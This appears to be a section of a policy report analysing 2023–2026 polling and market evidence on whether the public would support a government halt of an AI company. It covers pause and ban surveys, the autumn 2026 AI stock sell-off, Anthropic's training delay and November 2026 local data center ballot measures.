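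But non-attitudes cannot account for the whole majority. If everyone answered at random, supporters of a pause would lead in some polls and trail in others. In every 2023 poll on a pause described above, supporters outnumbered opponents, usually by at least two to one, even when the poll gave respondents an argument against a pause. It is therefore fairly clear that more people supported a pause than opposed it, though the size of the margin is uncertain.

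### Knowledge, demands and signatures in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of what people know about AI, what they want done and what they will do about it. The researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They asked about automation and AI together, with an emphasis on jobs, so the experiment is more relevant to the depth of opinion about AI policy than to a halt specifically.

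Most respondents did not know how systems such as ChatGPT work. The researchers offered them three answers: prediction techniques, a predefined set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. A correct answer could earn a small payment. Only 24 percent chose the correct answer, prediction, though a third would have got it right by guessing. Many respondents evidently had a mistaken picture of AI rather than no picture at all.

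Even so, demand for action was high. Among the 3,304 people in the control group, 64 percent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition on the subject.

The other respondents first read a statement by a fictitious politician. An optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. None of these shifts threatened the majority in favor of intervention. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they no longer detected any effect on policy preferences.

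This is mildly good news for someone relying on public support, because a single hostile message did little damage, and only briefly. But each respondent read just one statement. An official who had halted a major company would face months of hostile messages, along with real events that seemed to illustrate them.

About 43 percent of the full sample said they intended to sign one of three petitions, which matched the three political statements, but only around 3 percent signed one on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Roughly one respondent in a hundred therefore signed the pessimistic petition, which was the most hostile to AI.

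The drop from 43 to 3 percent overstates how little the answers meant. Respondents could reach the petition only through a link on the last screen, because the polling company would not allow it earlier, and people abandon tasks at the end of a survey. Battiston and colleagues also point out that 3 percent of the US population would be 6.8 million signatures, a large number for any petition. They did their fieldwork in 2024, before the incidents of 2026. Even so, almost everyone who said they would sign did not, though signing takes a minute or two.

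The pessimistic statement, about AI threatening jobs, made people more likely to want politicians to intervene but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The optimistic statement reduced that willingness by 3.0 points, and the balanced statement reduced it by 3.5.

### Slowing or stopping

In September 2026 several pollsters asked about stopping AI development within weeks of each other, and their results look contradictory.

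The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. The bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence completely. More than two-thirds of the voters agreed with the proposal, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

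The CBS News poll of September 18, by contrast, found support for slowing AI but not for stopping it, even though most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 30 gave adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent chose to slow down. The combined 77 percent is in line with the largest majorities for slower development. About two in five of that group wanted a stop.

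The Data for Progress and Quinnipiac results are compatible because the pollsters measured different things. A respondent who hears one proposal compares it with what they expect to happen otherwise, which here was probably no action, while a respondent who sees four options picks a favorite. Someone whose favorite is a slowdown may well accept a stop as a second choice.

A rough calculation shows how much the single-proposal result depends on such people. At least 67 percent agreed with the Sanders and Casar bill. If the two samples held similar views, 30 points of that support came from people whose first choice was a stop, and the other 37 came from people with a different first choice. If that second group all wanted to slow down, nearly four-fifths of those who favored slowing down accepted the bill. The samples were not identical, and the bill also included a new regulator and a ban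 on superintelligence, either of which could have attracted people who cared little about the pause. But it is hard to reach two-thirds without many supporters who would have preferred a weaker measure.

The same reading probably applies to the majority support for a pause that the Future of Life Institute found in 2025. If an official ordered a stop because of such a poll, perhaps three in ten adults would have wanted exactly that. The rest of the apparent majority would be judging whether the official had gone further than necessary.

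Three in ten is still a lot of people to support such a drastic step. Quinnipiac's option was broader than a halt because it would have applied to every American developer of powerful AI, so some who rejected it might accept an order against a single company that had behaved badly.

### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute ran the most useful test of alternatives. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. The survey presented three policies in every possible pair.

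Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the companies that produce AI models would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", which the AI Policy Institute also calls mandatory standards, companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from making biological weapons and AI from evading human control. Under the "ban", building AI systems more powerful than those that already exist would be illegal until further research had proved that such systems would be safe. The table gives the results from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

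| Choice | Result | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |

Voters preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation. These preferences form a consistent ranking, which is the same in both parties. Majority preferences do not always form one, because a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member's own preferences are consistent.

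The figures also limit how many people can have each policy as their first choice. A consistent voter whose favorite is the ban must choose it over both of the others. Only 21 percent chose it over standards, so at most 21 percent can have it as their favorite. By the same reasoning, at most 8 percent can have no regulation as theirs. For standards, the range is 44 to 66 percent. In one pairing 22 percent did not choose standards, and in the other 34 percent did not, so at most 56 percent passed over standards at least once and at least 44 percent chose them both times. The true figure is probably nearer 66 percent, since people who were not sure in one pairing are likely to have been not sure in the other.

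Support for the ban fell from 63 percent to 21 percent when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation. At least 42 percent of all voters, two-thirds of the apparent majority for a ban, therefore chose it in one pairing but not in the other. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the support as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", and the size of the drop is evidence for that reading.

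The wording gave standards an advantage. According to the survey report, the forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection. In these three questions, though, the description of standards mentions no drawbacks, such as slower innovation or an opening for China. It also comes close to guaranteeing results that few people would vote against, such as preventing biological weapons. The description of the ban is plainer and includes the word "illegal". Mentioning that standards might fail would probably narrow the gap, though 45 points is a large lead to attribute to wording alone.

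The institute campaigns for regulation, so it benefits from a result in which regulation wins every time. But it published its full questions and answers, and its finding that only a fifth of voters prefer a ban is reasonably close to Quinnipiac's 30 percent for a stop. The two pollsters used different methods, and the institute has no obvious reason to want support for a ban to look low.

### What the ranking means for a halt

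None of the three policies is a halt, but a halt can resemble the first or the second depending on the circumstances in which an official orders it.

The most favorable case for the second premise is a halt that enforces mandatory standards a state has already passed. Suppose a company releases a model that breaks the standards and refuses to withdraw it, and the governor orders the company to stop offering it. The order enforces the policy that voters preferred to every alternative. The governor can say that the company broke a rule that 78 percent of voters wanted, and critics would have to explain the purpose of a rule that nobody could enforce. Even in this case, the institute did not ask voters what should happen to a company that violates the standards. A fine would also enforce them, and some voters who want the standards may think a halt is too heavy a penalty.

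In a state without standards, an official who uses a general emergency power to stop a company is doing something closer to the ban. The company has broken no AI safety rule, and the official is stopping it because its system might be dangerous. Voter approval will depend on what people think the alternative was. The relevant result is 63 to 17 in favor if they think it was to leave the company alone, but 66 to 21 against if they think the government could have imposed safety standards instead.

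The official's opponents would have good reason to encourage the second comparison. A company could announce that it supports sensible safety rules but opposes a shutdown, even if it had spent the previous year lobbying against those rules. On these figures, about two-thirds of voters would agree with that position. The official would have to persuade people that there had been no time to write standards, which is plausible if AI agents are breaking into hospitals but much less so if the danger is a forecast.

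A company might also say that it already takes part in the federal government's voluntary review of new models. This defense looks weaker, because likely voters in the same survey preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. Most of them would presumably not think a voluntary program meets the standards they had in mind.

An official would find it hardest to defend halting a company that had complied with mandatory standards. The public would already have the policy it wanted most, and the halt would add something close to the public's second choice. The official could justify the halt with new evidence of danger, but not with the June poll.

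Support also depends on when the government would act. The institute asked voters to choose between a formal safety review before release and "light-touch oversight", in which companies would mostly test their own models and the government "would step in mainly after problems occur". Voters preferred the safety review by 68 to 20 percent. A power to halt, without any review beforehand, is a way of stepping in after problems occur, so California's proposed shutdown power would fit public opinion better as the last stage of a system of reviews than as a substitute for one.

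The poll's ban also differs from a halt because, like a pause, it would cover every company and leave existing products on sale. Voters may be more comfortable punishing one offender than restraining an industry. A halt that only stopped a company from training its next model would let them keep the products they use, but one that withdrew a model from sale would make them give up more than the ban would.

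### The "off switch"

In the same survey, 86 percent of likely voters agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 6 percent disagreed. Agreement was 84 percent among 2024 Trump voters and 89 percent among Harris voters. An official defending a halt would want to quote this result more than any other in the survey, but it supports a halt less than it seems to.

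People can want a switch to exist without wanting anyone to use it. Most train passengers want an emergency brake but would be annoyed with anyone who pulled it without a good reason. The statement did not specify a reason for using the switch, any drawbacks of using it, or who would control it. A company that could shut down its own model would satisfy the statement even if it did not intend to let a governor do so.

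The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it did not specify a mechanism. Its report describes three layers of control that researchers discuss. Governments or chipmakers can restrict access to the specialized hardware that advanced AI needs. Companies can cut off customers' access to a model already in use or disable some of its abilities, without necessarily shutting it down. As a last resort, someone can cut the power or the network connection to a data center. A respondent could have had any of these in mind, and only some would amount to a halt.

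The agree-or-disagree format probably also raised measured support. Between 82 and 86 percent of respondents agreed with each of the survey's three statements about keeping AI under control. When the institute used other formats to ask about government oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions. The lowest figure was for government safety testing, after respondents had read arguments for and against it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would raise the agree-or-disagree figures, but it may explain only part of the difference because the questions covered different subjects.

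Responses to another of the three statements show that people can agree with a statement that implies a ban and still choose a different policy. Eighty-two percent of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them. Taken literally, that is a conditional ban. Yet 66 percent of the same respondents chose standards over the temporary ban. Because the two figures add up to 148 percent, at least 48 percent of the sample must have done both. Their answers may be consistent, since AI can become more powerful without becoming smarter than humans, and the standards on offer included measures to keep AI under human control.

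The 86 percent is more useful to a legislator who wants to create a power to order a halt than to the official who must later decide whether to use it. The legislator would still have to specify who would hold that power, and voters have given little guidance on that. Balara reported little agreement among voters in the December 2025 Fox News poll about who should regulate AI.

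## Whether support would survive job and market losses

The third premise is that people who support a halt would still support it after it had hurt their jobs or savings. The evidence is indirect. Some poll questions include a downside of slowing AI, others cover what people expect AI to do to jobs, and investors had several occasions in autumn 2026 to price in a slower AI industry. The premise remains unproven and looks weaker for savings than for jobs.

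Most pollsters who mention a downside to slowing AI mention the same one, that AI will arrive later. Respondents to the 2025 Axios poll, for example, accepted that breakthroughs might take longer. They would be giving up a future benefit, such as an earlier cancer drug, that they have never had and would never know when to have expected. A halt would also cause losses that people feel, such as a layoff, a smaller retirement account, or a program that stops working in the middle of a project.

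People usually mind losing something more than they mind failing to gain it, a tendency called loss aversion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of their 1979 theory of how people make risky choices. In 1992 they estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. That estimate came from 25 graduate students choosing between hypothetical gambles, so it is a poor basis for forecasting elections. Loss aversion is still a reason to expect that polls which mention only forgone gains overstate support for a policy that takes things away.

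### Costs that pollsters have named

In 2025, Gallup asked one of the clearest trade-off questions in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure.

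The question gave both options a drawback, which makes it fairer than most. But the word "maintain" implies that the country already has safety rules, so choosing speed would mean giving them up. Loss aversion would push respondents toward keeping the rules, but it would push them against a halt, which would threaten a product or a job.

The table lists the main questions that set a slower approach against a stated cost.

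| Poll | What the slower option gives up | Slower side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2025 | Earlier breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Faster growth in AI capabilities | 80% | 9% |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | Faster AI progress | 54% | 23% |
| Balara, Dec. 2025 | Rapid progress to stay ahead of China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Navigator Research | Local jobs, growth and competitiveness from data centers | 4 points ahead | – |

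The last row has the smallest lead, and it is the only one in which respondents heard about jobs. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports an experiment in which respondents read a case for building more data centers and then a reply. The case for building promised a stronger economy, well-paid local jobs and an edge over countries like China. A reply that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by 4 points. A reply that accepted more building, as long as it protected consumers and the environment and technology companies paid their share, won by 44.

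The 4-point lead is small for a reply that combined claims that data centers drain energy, harm health, raise prices and enrich billionaires. Someone who opposes a data center may have no view on whether a company should keep training its models, so the result doesn't apply directly to a halt. But it does suggest that the large majorities for going slowly on AI shrink when the other side can promise jobs.

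The AI Policy Institute found something similar in June 2026. Likely voters preferred banning local data centers to allowing them without AI rules, by 57 to 21 percent. But they preferred a data center with safety rules and job protections such as retraining to a ban, by 47 to 38 percent. The institute bundled the job protections with several other rules, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the job protections.

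None of the questions in the table mentions a recession, a fall in share prices, or people losing jobs they already have. Navigator's poll mentioned jobs, but only those that data centers might create. Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026) came closer on November 6, the morning after a steep fall in share prices, when it asked whether controlling the technology boom should take precedence over economic growth. But that was an open vote for the website's readers, not a survey of the electorate.

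The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 covered economic goals, but respondents rated the importance of each goal separately and did not have to choose between them. About eight in ten rated protecting workers highly, roughly as many as did so for keeping AI under human control, Ortutay and Sanders reported. About half rated promoting innovation highly. If both of the top figures were exactly 80 percent, at least 60 percent of adults must have rated both human control and protecting workers highly. Those goals are usually compatible, but they would conflict if a halt led to several thousand layoffs, and the poll does not show which one people would then put first.

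A pollster could cheaply run a better test by describing the same halt to everyone, then telling a random third of the sample nothing about losses, another third that 5,000 people would lose their jobs, and the rest that retirement accounts would fall by a tenth. Differences in support between the groups would show how much each loss affects it. Respondents would still only be imagining the loss, so past halts that caused real losses are a useful check on any poll.

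### Falling behind China

Pollsters have asked about China more often than about savings. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 79 percent of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. At least 59 percent of the sample therefore held both views. Vigers and Lall conclude that people prefer safety even though they want the country to lead. That reading is fair, but Gallup did not ask those people whether they would still want the rules if keeping them meant losing the lead.

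The wish to lead is also milder than Gallup's 79 percent figure suggests. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used a finer scale, reported in June that 43 percent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. The first two groups total 77 percent, close to Gallup's figure. So a little over half of the people who call leadership important seem to feel strongly about it, and an official who ordered a halt would have the most to fear from them.

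In Pew's survey, older people and Republicans were more likely to rate American leadership as extremely or very important. The share was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30. It was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats, counting people who lean toward each party. The majority who think AI is moving too fast was already smaller among Republicans than among Democrats. If an opponent of the halt persuaded people that it was helping Beijing, Republican support would probably fall first.

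Thirty-six percent of Americans told Pew that China was more advanced in AI than the United States, and only 12 percent said the United States was ahead. It is unclear whether this belief raises or lowers support for slowing AI. Some of the 36 percent may think the race is already lost and see little harm in slowing down, while others will want to catch up.

### Work lost to a halt and work lost to AI

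Some people would lose their jobs soon after a halt. The company would lose revenue and might lay off engineers, salespeople and support staff. Businesses that had built products on its models would have to switch to a rival or close a service.

The effect on construction would depend on how long investors expected the restrictions to last and whether they expected more. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in September that the large cloud companies would "just all stop building data centers" if AI progress slowed (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Electricians and concrete crews far from the halted company's offices would then lose contracts, as would the factories that make chips and cooling equipment.

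Voters would weigh this against the jobs they expect AI to destroy if nobody stops it. In the CBS News poll of May 2026, 65 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, 18 percent expected an increase, and 17 percent expected no effect. Majorities of both Democrats (74 percent) and Republicans (56 percent) expected a reduction. When asked about AI companies' motives, 78 percent of adults said the companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers.

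In a 2026 Gallup poll, 79 percent expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Only 6 percent expected more, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup's figure may be higher than that of CBS News because Gallup asked about a longer period. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose 13 points in one year, to 75 percent.

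A governor could therefore present a halt as protection for workers, and many people would be ready to believe it. In a Fox News poll of April 2026, voters said by 56 to 21 percent that AI hurts job creation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). A company that had spent years advertising how much labor its product saves would find it awkward to defend the product as a source of jobs.

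Halting one company would protect few jobs, because an employer who wants to automate a call center could buy a model from a rival. A government that wanted to save many jobs would have to restrict the whole industry or regulate how employers use AI. Retraining is a milder response to the fear of job losses because it lets AI development continue. In June 2026, two-thirds of Americans supported on-the-job programs that teach workers to use AI, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026).

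The timing also hurts the official politically, because layoffs caused by a halt would come within weeks, whereas Gallup's respondents were thinking about effects over a decade. A data center electrician will know why the work stopped, but a bookkeeper whose employer puts off automation for a year will probably never hear that the job was at risk.

In the April Fox News poll, 42 percent of voters said AI hurts the national economy, 27 percent said it helps, and 30 percent said it makes no difference. Some of those who see harm or no difference presumably expect a slower AI industry to leave the economy no worse off, or even to help it. If construction and share prices fell after a halt, these voters would face losses they had not expected, and any support based on that expectation might not last long.

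On balance, the job question is less dangerous to the official than it first appears. Most people already think of AI as a threat to employment, so the company's supporters would have to change that belief before they could campaign on jobs. They could campaign on savings without having to do this first.

### Who owns shares and how much depends on AI

A fall in share prices affects many more voters than layoffs at one company. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58 percent of American families owned shares, mostly through retirement accounts and funds. The wealthiest tenth of households holds close to nine-tenths of all shares by value, so people who can wait for prices to recover would bear most of the losses in a crash. But a family with a modest account still notices a bad quarter, and a retired couple that sells shares every month to pay bills cannot wait long.

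Exposure to the market rises with age, at least until retirement. People aged 65 and over, the group most likely to call the pace of AI too fast in YouGov's May 2026 poll, are also more likely than adults under 30 to have savings at stake and to care about staying ahead of China. Adults under 30, meanwhile, are increasingly worried about jobs. If a crash followed a halt, support might hold up better among the young, even though fewer of them called the pace too fast.

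US economic growth has depended heavily on the AI boom. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4 percent of the economy, accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That figure probably overstates the country's dependence on AI, because the category includes ordinary computers and software. Furman pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices might have been lower and other industries might have grown more.

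The stock market depends on AI partly through a few very large companies. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value between October 6 and November 20, 2026, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 4.4 percent on the day that Newsweek described as a $3 trillion wipeout, which implies that the whole market was worth roughly $70 trillion. On that estimate, Nvidia's losses accounted for three to four percentage points of the S&P 500's 11.6 percent fall over those six weeks, or about a third of it.

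A halt could hurt savers who have never owned shares in the halted company. OpenAI, for instance, had no public shareholders in autumn 2026 because it had postponed its stock market listing to 2027. An order against it would still affect retirement accounts that hold shares in Nvidia and the other companies that supply OpenAI or invest in it.

### The September call for a slowdown

U.S. stocks fell slightly on Monday, September 14, 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the weekend calling for a deliberate, global slowdown in AI development and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, was down 1.3 percent early in the day but closed 0.6 percent lower, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 0.5 percent, though more of its stocks rose than fell. Nvidia dropped 3.4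 percent.

Some of the biggest technology companies gained. During the morning Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5 and 6 percent. In Roytburg's article, Luria attributed the gains to the ability of companies like Microsoft and Google to stop adding data centers, keep earning money from those they had, and end up with more cash. The closing figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) fit this account. Communication services, the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.8 percent, and technology, which contains Nvidia, fell 1.7 percent.

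This did almost no harm to people with index funds, because those funds hold both the chipmakers and their customers. It would have harmed construction workers more, because Alphabet would otherwise have spent the savings that pleased its shareholders on building.

The fall on September 14 is weak evidence of how markets would react to a halt, however. Some of it had nothing to do with AI, because oil cost more than $100 a barrel that day and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds briefly reached 5 percent. More importantly, investors were reacting to an essay, and nobody had stopped any AI work. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real and pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training.

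### The autumn sell-off

The larger fall began three weeks later. From October 6 to November 20, Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent. No halt caused these losses; Bomey attributes them to falling confidence that spending on AI could continue, tighter credit, and a scandal that led to the exit of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On November 20, Reuters reported that regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting.

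Politics contributed to the sell-off on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent, their worst one-day losses since April 2025. According to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, investors feared that the victorious Democrats would slow data center construction, and voters in several states had just backed restrictions. Analysts gave the same explanation in AFP's *Trump blames Democrats winning midterms for US stocks' fall*.

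The S&P 500 fell about nine times as much on November 5 as on September 14. Investors probably took the election more seriously than chief executives' calls for a slowdown because legislators and governors can enforce limits, while executives can change their minds. The market was also more nervous by November, after a month of bad news about AI spending. Even so, the prospect of government limits seems able to cause a serious fall before any official signs an order.

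Someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 lost $1,160 on paper between October 6 and November 20. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median family with retirement accounts had about $87,000 in them. If 60 percent of that was in shares of large American companies and the rest held its value, the family lost about $6,000. With all of it in those shares, the family would have lost about $10,000. Balances have probably grown since 2022, which would make the losses larger.

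On the same assumptions, the family lost about $2,300 on November 5 alone. That day's loss is the closest thing to a market estimate of the effect of government limits on AI, but it is a rough one. Investors were guessing about restrictions on a whole industry's buildings, whereas a halt would hit one company, so the loss from a halt could be smaller. It could also be larger, because the halt would have actually happened and investors might fear that other companies were next.

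Some of these losses shrink over time. By November 30 the S&P 500 was 3.6 percent below its September 14 close, and many savers look at their accounts only a few times a year. But an index that has fallen 11.6 percent must rise about 13 percent to recover, and an official can't choose when that happens. A governor who signed an order two years before an election would be much better placed than one who signed it in September of an election year.

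On the evening of November 5, within hours of the market's fall, President Trump told Americans that their 401(k)s, the retirement accounts that many employers offer, had dropped, and he blamed the Democrats' victories (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump blames Democrats for stock market plunge after sweeping midterm victories*). He also said that voters should blame themselves (Berkowitz, 2026, *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*). An official who ordered a halt should expect to be blamed for losses in personal savings in the same way.

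### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows people's intentions and values). It might extend the delay if progress is disappointing. Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

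Stock prices kept rising. Anthropic closed up 15.9 percent, adding $190 billion to its value for a total of $1.42 trillion, according to a Korean news site (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The S&P 500 gained 0.65 percent and the Nasdaq 1.45 percent.

Advocates of a slowdown can fairly use this against the claim that any delay destroys value. Some investors apparently thought that more attention to safety made the company more trustworthy. But bargain hunting probably contributed, since the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Anthropic had also reportedly found weaknesses in encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and that news sent the shares of several cybersecurity companies up by 8 to 12 percent. AI shares were also swinging widely in both directions. Six days earlier, Nvidia and Anthropic had given back part of a one-day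 rally, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026).

The delay was also very different from a halt because Anthropic chose it, set its length and kept selling every model it had. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A government order that took Anthropic's best model off the market would cut its revenue the same day, and shareholders would not know when the order would end.

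Amodei does want a law that could lead to a halt, by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Investors bought the shares anyway. They may have thought such a law unlikely, or expected it to do more harm to less careful rivals. A halt under rules known in advance might alarm investors less than a surprise halt, and voters' preference for mandatory standards also points toward setting rules in advance.

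### Opinion before and after the fall

Millions of people lost money on AI shares within six weeks in the autumn of 2026. Polls asking the same question in September and again in late November could have shown whether these people became less willing to slow the industry down. But the latest of the national polls on pace described above ended on September 28, eight days before Nvidia's shares peaked. The later poll on superintelligence can't show a change because it has no earlier result to compare with.

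Even perfect polls taken before and after the losses would be hard to interpret. People who lost money because of doubts about AI spending and a scandal at Nvidia had no reason to blame those who wanted AI to go slower, and some may have concluded that the industry had been reckless. A crash might also make AI seem less powerful and therefore less frightening, which would lower support for a halt for reasons unrelated to people's financial losses.

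Americans expressed a view on AI during the sell-off when people in ten states voted on limits to data centers on November 3, four weeks after the market had begun to slide. They had not yet seen the worst of the sell-off, because the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent two days after the vote and another 3.7 percent in a single session 17 days after it.

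## Votes on local data center bans in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. The side against data centers won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. These votes are the closest test so far of whether people will stop AI projects at some cost to themselves, because a town that rejects a data center also gives up construction work and tax revenue.

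The results are good evidence that promises of investment often fail to overcome local opposition to data centers. They are much weaker evidence of how voters would react to a halt on AI, which would take away things people already have.

### Bans, size limits and advisory questions

The measures varied a great deal in force. The table sorts Bonatesta's list by what each would have done.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
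|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban on large data centers, or on all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Passed |
| Permission for a site or terms for a developer | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Failed |
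| Advisory question | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | All went against data centers |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Twenty of the 41 measures were therefore bans of some kind, counting the Maine moratoriums as bans with an end date.

For an AI company, a size limit can be as bad as a full ban. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The data center Meta planned in Piqua, Ohio, could have used up to 1,400 megawatts. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio and Bonatesta counts three, probably because Bonatesta classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

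Voters do not seem to have been more cautious about opposing data centers when the result had legal force. In advisory votes, where they could express annoyance without giving anything up, nearly 80 percent in Joliet, Illinois, said the city council should not approve data centers for AI, and between 74 and 83 percent in four other Illinois townships voted against them (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Binding measures passed by similar margins. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, chose by 80 percent to 20 to limit new data centers to 25 megawatts (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*), and binding measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana and Granville, also in Ohio, passed with more than 70 percent (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The comparison is rough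 because the advisory and binding votes took place in different communities.

### Piqua, Janesville and Harwood

Piqua, a city of 20,000, gave up the most definite project of the three. Meta planned to spend $1 billion there, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Much of such a budget usually goes on chips and servers made elsewhere, so the city would have gained mainly construction work, a fairly small number of permanent jobs, and taxes. Voters banned all data centers in the city. They also recalled three members of the city commission, including the mayor, removing them before their terms ended.

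*Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) described both results as overwhelming. But the city held the vote as a special election, and residents had to take an extra step to participate (Mobley, 2026, *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*). People with strong feelings are more likely to do that, so the margin may exaggerate how united the city was. Still, enough residents cared about a construction project to remove officials over it.

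In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents proposed requiring voters' approval for any development worth more than $450 million on the empty site of a former General Motors plant. A plan for a data center there had already failed. The proposal passed with 62.82 percent of the vote, according to Schulz (2026), in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*.

Because there was no live project, Janesville's voters were accepting a higher risk that the site would stay empty rather than giving up a known number of jobs or amount of tax revenue. Business groups had campaigned on that risk, pointing out that the land already needed a $30 million environmental cleanup. After the vote, the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said that almost no other American community requires a referendum for land development and that investors could go elsewhere. Cathy Erdman,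 a volunteer for the measure, said it made local government more accountable after the city had been slow to answer residents' concerns. More than three in five voters supported the measure, although the loss of the town's largest factory might have been expected to make them side with the business groups.

Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people near Fargo, was the exception. Its mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer Applied Digital in July 2025, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The public learned of the company's multibillion-dollar data center in August, and the city council approved it in September. Residents who felt they had no say formed a group called Voices of Harwood and wrote an amendment to the city charter.

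The amendment would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by evidence before the city could approve a large project (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). It would not have banned any projects. Applied Digital's existing project was exempt, so the jobs and economic benefits the company had promised from it did not depend on the vote. The amendment could have affected later projects, perhaps including an expansion of the site to as much as 900 acres.

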